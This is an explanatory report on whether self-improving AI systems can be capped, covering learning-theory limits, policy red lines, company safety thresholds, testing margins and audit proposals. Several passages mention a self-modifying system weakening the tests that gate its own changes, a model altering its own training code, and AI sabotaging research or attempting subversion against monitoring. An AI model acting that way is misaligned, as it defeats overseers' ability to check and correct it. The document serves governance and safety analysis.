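Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study a different danger in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. A system that keeps making changes to itself that look useful may lose its ability to learn. They call this the utility-learning tension.

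The answer depends on the system's capacity, usually measured by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of examples that a family of rules can sort into two classes in every possible way. Suppose the examples are points on a line, and each rule sorts them by whether a polynomial is positive or negative there. Polynomials of degree 9 can produce any sorting of ten points, even a random one. A perfect fit to ten examples is therefore no evidence that the rule will be right about an eleventh. A system that raises the degree whenever this improves the fit can reach a perfect score on its data without learning anything that applies to new examples.

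Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying learner can guarantee learning from a finite sample, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the full set of rules it could ever reach has a finite VC dimension. Limiting the capacity of each version is not enough. A thousand versions may together fit many different patterns, even if each contains only a single rule and so has no flexibility of its own.

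To keep this guarantee, they propose accepting a change only if it passes two tests. The new version must stay within a family of rules whose capacity was fixed in advance, and it must beat the old version on separate data by a margin that grows with capacity. With a million test examples, the required margin is 2 percentage points for a capacity of 100 and 20 percentage points for a capacity of 10,000, ignoring constants and a small term for confidence.

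These tests limit how many times a system can improve itself. For example, a system might start with an error rate of 30 percent when the best rule in the permitted family has an error rate of 10 percent. If every accepted change must lower the true error by at least one percentage point, the system can make at most 20 changes.

But limiting a system's capacity doesn't limit its capability, since the system could stay within the permitted family and still find a rule far better than any human's. A single program that perfectly distinguishes winning chess positions from losing ones has a VC dimension of zero, because it can sort any set of positions in only one way, while a huge family of random rules has a high VC dimension and may be useless.

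Unlimited capacity wouldn't reliably stop a system from improving either. The theorem rules out a worst-case guarantee, but the system could still learn well from real data. Large neural networks often do so with far more capacity than one would choose based on such guarantees.

The result matters more for limits that developers teach a system through training. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that if a system keeps increasing its own capacity without bound, a finite number of corrections may no longer generalize. A model trained not to alter its own training code might then do so in an unfamiliar situation, even though neither the model nor any person had tried to remove the restriction.

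The two tests also need protection. Wang and colleagues point out that a system that can modify the tests may have a reason to weaken them, since they block changes it would otherwise make. Designers could make the tests unchangeable, enforce them from outside the system, or add another test for changes to the tests. The last option leads to a regress, which Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved.

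### What a proof of a cap would need

Yampolskiy would like to be able to program a system to improve itself to a certain level, then pause and wait for instructions. To prove that a system will do this, its designers would have to show that the cap is an invariant, a property that stays true through every change. They would need to define the cap precisely, then prove that the first version stays within it, that every permitted change preserves both the cap and the rule for permitting changes, and that no change can bypass that rule. A proof about one version's code doesn't automatically cover the next, although Yampolskiy suspects that proving a slightly modified version safe is easier than starting again.

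Programmers can already prove invariants such as memory safety, which means a program never reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. The definition refers only to the program and the machine. Any violation happens at an identifiable step, so a proof can show that no step causes one. Programmers can also prove separate parts safe and combine the results, if the parts interact in specified ways.

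Proving that a system stays within a cap such as "this system can't help an untrained person make a biological weapon" would require a formal model of people and laboratories, because whether an answer helps depends on what the person already knows, what equipment they have and what they can learn elsewhere. The proof would have to cover every possible question and every scaffold, including ones nobody has invented yet. It would also have to account for sentences that are harmless individually but harmful together, and for systems that each stay within the cap but exceed it by working together. The weights also contain no readable plan that could be used in a proof.

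Designers can exactly specify simpler limits, such as how many operations a program may perform, which files it may open or what form its output may take. A program that can output only legal chess moves will not write instructions for a weapon, however well it plays. Such a limit may be enough for a narrow service.

A general assistant has to produce free text or code, so its designers would have to rely more on limits on resources such as computing power. Suppose they prove that no version will use more than 10^15 operations per answer. As with a limit on training, every rewrite could obey this limit and still be more capable than the last. To cap capability, the designers would also have to prove that no algorithm can do the dangerous task in 10^15 operations. Computer scientists have proved few strong results of this kind even for precisely defined mathematical problems, and nobody has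 defined most dangerous tasks that precisely.

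## What rules and measurements could keep a cap in place?

If nobody can prove that a self-modifying system will stay below a dangerous level of capability, people have to keep it there with rules and measurements. A rule can limit the finished system, as most caps do, or restrict how much AI helps to build the next one. Either way, someone has to be able to tell when a company has broken the rule.

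### Keeping AI out of AI development

*A Narrow Path*, a policy plan from 2024, proposes measures meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. It sets four conditions:

- No AI system improves AI systems.
- No AI system can break out of the environment it runs in.
- No AI system is unbounded.
- No AI system has enough general intelligence to reach a superhuman level at general tasks.

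The ban on AI improving AI protects the other three conditions, because a capped system that designs better training methods can help produce a successor far above its cap. The plan would keep AI from having "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs", but would let it correct typos or write trivial functions.

*Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024) objects that this condition is too burdensome and has no clear boundary. For example, a programmer might have an AI assistant write a function that searches for good training settings, then edit the result. The programmer could have written the function alone, only more slowly, and it is unclear how much time the assistant must save before its role counts as major. Companies would also push hard for a loose interpretation. The plan's authors replied that the rule covers only "found systems", which come from mathematical optimization,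 and not code that people write. The critic answered that ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system would still fall under it.

The condition would restrict far more work now. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. In August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work, meaning it completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work. "Major role" could mean leading the work, in which case a ban would affect about a quarter of it, or collaborating, in which case a ban would affect nearly all of it. But the condition is also harder to dismiss now, because the feedback loop it was meant to prevent is already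 partly in place.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior scientists from China and the West, proposed a narrower red line in 2024. It would forbid AI systems to copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve the step and help with it. Companies can obey this rule more easily. For example, OpenAI's engineers directed the work that GPT-5.3-Codex did on its own training, so it had both approval and assistance. But the rule does little to protect a cap, because a company could approve a hundred improvements in a row and end up with a system far above any limit it had promised to keep.

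Approval can also become a formality. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, as saying he barely looks at raw code anymore, and they argue that approval means nothing if the person giving it doesn't understand the work. They also cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Researchers in the survey doubted that anyone could define a good red line for it. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the real danger. For example, the share of code that AI writes is concrete and easy to count but a poor guide to the pace of research.

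### What the companies' thresholds trigger

AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for research ability instead of banning AI from research. Anthropic's is the most detailed. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers for at most five times their cost. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, AI is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

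Doubling here refers to the progress itself, not researchers' productivity. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year for progress to double. The comparison is with both the expected pace and the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) quotes or summarizes the 2025 frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which use different measures.

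| Framework | What it measures | Level that triggers action | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Ability to replace research staff, and the pace of AI progress | Full replacement, or a doubled pace that AI plausibly caused and that seems likely to rise further | Work toward published safety goals, and publish a risk report |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Help that a model gives OpenAI's researchers | Equivalent to giving each one a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger safeguards |
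| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Ability in machine-learning research | Could significantly accelerate AI development | High security measures |

OpenAI's wording may soon be out of date. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began revising its framework in August, when its Astra model neared the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

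That case also shows that a threshold can trigger stronger safeguards without capping a model's capabilities. By September 1, when it published *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, its first model at that level. It strengthened the safeguards and went ahead with the release. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company did temporarily stop training and testing its strongest models while it worked on safety and security.

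Anthropic's commitments are also weaker than a cap. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company commits to pursue the goals in a separate safety roadmap at the automated research threshold, whatever its competitors do. These goals include keeping central logs of all critical development activities and using AI to search them for problems. Anthropic calls the goals public goals, "not hard commitments". It promises to delay development if necessary, but only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its competitors have strong safety measures.

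The threshold has also been hard to define. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. The current policy no longer includes that threshold, although Anthropic writes that adding earlier thresholds may be sensible. Anthropic revised its definition of doubled progress in April and again in July, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

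The July revision clarified that the threshold isn't crossed if AI's help only offsets the growing difficulty of research. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and AI doubles it, the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic reasons that such a trend will probably continue instead of accelerating. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway improvement, but steady progress will still pass any fixed cap.

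It is also hard to tell whether progress has doubled. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is 1.9 times the earlier pace, just under double, and its plausible range includes values above and below double.

### Why a failed test is not an upper limit

A system that solves a fair test problem has the ability to solve it, but a failure shows only that it didn't succeed with the prompts, tools and computing power the testers tried. Test results therefore give a lower bound on ability, whereas a cap needs an upper bound. Developers can try to argue for an upper bound, for example by showing that a system fails at much easier tasks even when experts do all they can to help it, but they are still making an inference about methods nobody has tried yet.

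Testers have missed simple methods before. In a 2024 review of its policy's first year, Anthropic reported that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Safeguards can also hide what a model can do. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's announcement that Claude Fable 5 would be less effective at some work. The company justified this limit by pointing to recursive self-improvement. Users would not see when the limit applied, and Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. An outside tester who measured the public model on such work could underestimate what the same model can do inside the company.

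One remedy is a safety margin between the tested level and the dangerous one. Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute. The company dropped this number in 2024 because testing was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer it needed. The sixfold buffer was also small. Davidson and colleagues found single techniques that improved performance as much as a more than twentyfold increase in training compute would, and if effective compute grows tenfold a year, ordinary progress uses up a sixfold buffer in about nine months.

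To see what a better margin would require, suppose a rule bans any system that has an 80 percent chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. Testers find that a new system can complete 32-hour tasks at that rate, so it passes.

A user then gives the system twenty times as many tokens as the testers did, without retraining it or changing its scaffold. In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, an increase of that size lengthened the tasks the best models could complete from about two hours to fourteen. The same sevenfold gain would take this system from 32 hours to 224, or more than five working weeks.

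To stay under 40 hours after such a gain, the system would have to test below 5.7 hours. If the rule lets the developer upgrade the system between annual tests, the margin may also have to cover a year of general progress. Anthropic reports that the length of tasks models can complete has been doubling about every four months, which is an eightfold gain in a year. If the two gains are independent, they multiply to a 56-fold gain, and the system would have to test below 43 minutes.

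| What the margin covers | Possible gain | Highest safe test result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 40 hours |
| Twenty times as many tokens | 7-fold | 5.7 hours |
| A year of general progress | 8-fold | 5 hours |
| Both | 56-fold | 43 minutes |

A 43-minute limit would be very strict. When Chan and colleagues wrote their paper, published in March 2026, the most advanced model METR had measured could already complete 70-minute software tasks with 80 percent reliability. The example also leaves out large groups of copies, for which there is no comparable measurement. But the sevenfold gain comes from cybersecurity and would be smaller in many other fields.

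Better testing can reduce the margin. If testers use as many tokens as any later user could afford, their result already includes the sevenfold gain. If they also repeat the test every four months, the margin has to cover only one doubling, and a system that tests below 20 hours could pass. Repeat testing works only if someone can withdraw a system that fails a later test and the developer does not release its weights.

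### Estimating the strength of the loop

Regulators would need to measure the feedback loop to learn how quickly a system's ability will grow, because testing the ability itself does not reveal this. They could estimate, for example, the gain, surviving share and hardness in Burtsev's model, along with the delay in each cycle.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 indicators of how far AI has automated AI research. Eleven of these could help estimate the quantities in Burtsev's model, though they were not designed for it.

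| Quantity | Indicators | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a better AI researcher | Scores on research tasks; trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams; staff surveys | Test tasks are tidier than real research, and staff misjudge the time they save |
| Share that survives the pipeline | Defects in AI-generated work; how researchers spend their time; AI's role in major decisions | Reviewers miss defects, and companies may define them differently |
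| Delay | Lists of what AI may do without human approval | Written permissions may not match practice, and approval is only part of the delay |
| Hardening of research | Yearly fall in the computing needed for a fixed score, compared with researcher headcount, uses of computing power, and computing's share of research spending | The fall has several causes, and the figures are commercially sensitive |

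The other three indicators concern trust and cover tests for misaligned behavior, experiments on whether a company's monitoring would catch an AI system that sabotages research, and a count of real attempts at subversion. A rise in such attempts would be a reason to doubt the other figures, especially those that AI systems helped produce.

Repeating the same trial with each new generation of models would give the best estimate of the gain. Analysts could estimate how much harder research is getting by comparing its outputs with its inputs. If efficiency doubles while research effort quadruples, the returns to research are 0.5, and Burtsev's hardness is 2.

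The indicators cover delay least. None directly records how long a company takes to start using a new model to develop its successor, although a company could easily log the dates. Regulators could also control this delay. Bodkin and colleagues mention a proposal by Lifland and colleagues for a mandatory lag before developers may use a new model for AI research. In Burtsev's model, a loop with a reproduction number of 2 and a half-year cycle can multiply a lead by at most four in a year. Lengthening the cycle to a full year reduces that maximum to two. The lag gives people more time to respond but does not lower the reproduction number.

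Even good data might not settle whether gains amplify. Suppose the indicators give a gain of 1.5, a surviving share of 0.7 and a hardness of 1.5. The reproduction number is then 0.7 (1.5 × 0.7 ÷ 1.5), and gains fade. But if each figure could be wrong by 30 percent in either direction, the true number could be anywhere from about 0.26 to 1.7, so gains could either fade or amplify.

Chan and colleagues add that most of their indicators measure automation that has already happened. They also warn that AI might do nearly all of the research but still have to wait for people to choose its direction. If AI then took over that choice, progress could accelerate dramatically, but the indicators would hardly change.

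Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish such data, including reports on productivity, the use of AI agents, and how often people intervene in the agents' work. According to Bodkin and colleagues, neither company has said what level on these measures would make it stop or slow down. Companies also disagree about what they are measuring. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some count any AI contribution to a better model as recursive self-improvement, while others count only fully autonomous work.

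### The missing inspection method

An inspector of a training loop would need a complete record of what ran, a test that covers the best available scaffold and token budget, and good reason to think that the next round will not pass the threshold. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues found essentially no technical work on how to demonstrate this, and described measurement reliable enough for governance as the field's "most underpopulated niche". They used a sample of 1,250 papers and could not see unpublished work inside companies, so they may have missed an existing method. But they found few papers of any kind on loops that run without human review, the loops an inspector would worry about most.

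Bodkin and colleagues later proposed comprehension audits, in October, to address a related problem. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as a change to the training recipe, and interviews the people responsible for it. They may not use AI during the interview. At least one of them must thoroughly understand each key part of the design and how it behaves. If nobody does, they must stop work on it, and on any release that depends on it, until they can explain it. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses permission to release models.

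Such audits could slow a loop to a speed that people can follow, and they give companies a definite point to stop. They would also catch a general decline in understanding. If nobody understands 10 percent of a company's projects, 20 random audits have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one of them. But if nobody understands just one project in a thousand, the same 20 audits have a 2 percent chance of finding it.

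Comprehension audits also don't measure a model's abilities. Bodkin and colleagues don't expect researchers to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can. A team could understand every line of a new training method and pass the audit without knowing that the resulting model will exceed its cap.

OpenAI called for common measurements across the industry in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* in September. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* describes its later, more specific proposal, under which the industry would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities and raise them as confidence in safety improves. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI has not specified where the limits should be. It suggests judging when a model reaches one by using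 perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests.

Perplexity is easy to measure and compare over time, so it is useful for tracking base models. But it would miss most of the ways a system could exceed a cap. A model's perplexity stays the same when the model gets a better scaffold, more tokens per answer or a million copies to work with, so the other tests would have to detect these gains.

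METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most extensive outside inspection so far. METR estimated how much the company's progress had sped up, but did not try to certify that the next model would stay below any particular capability level.
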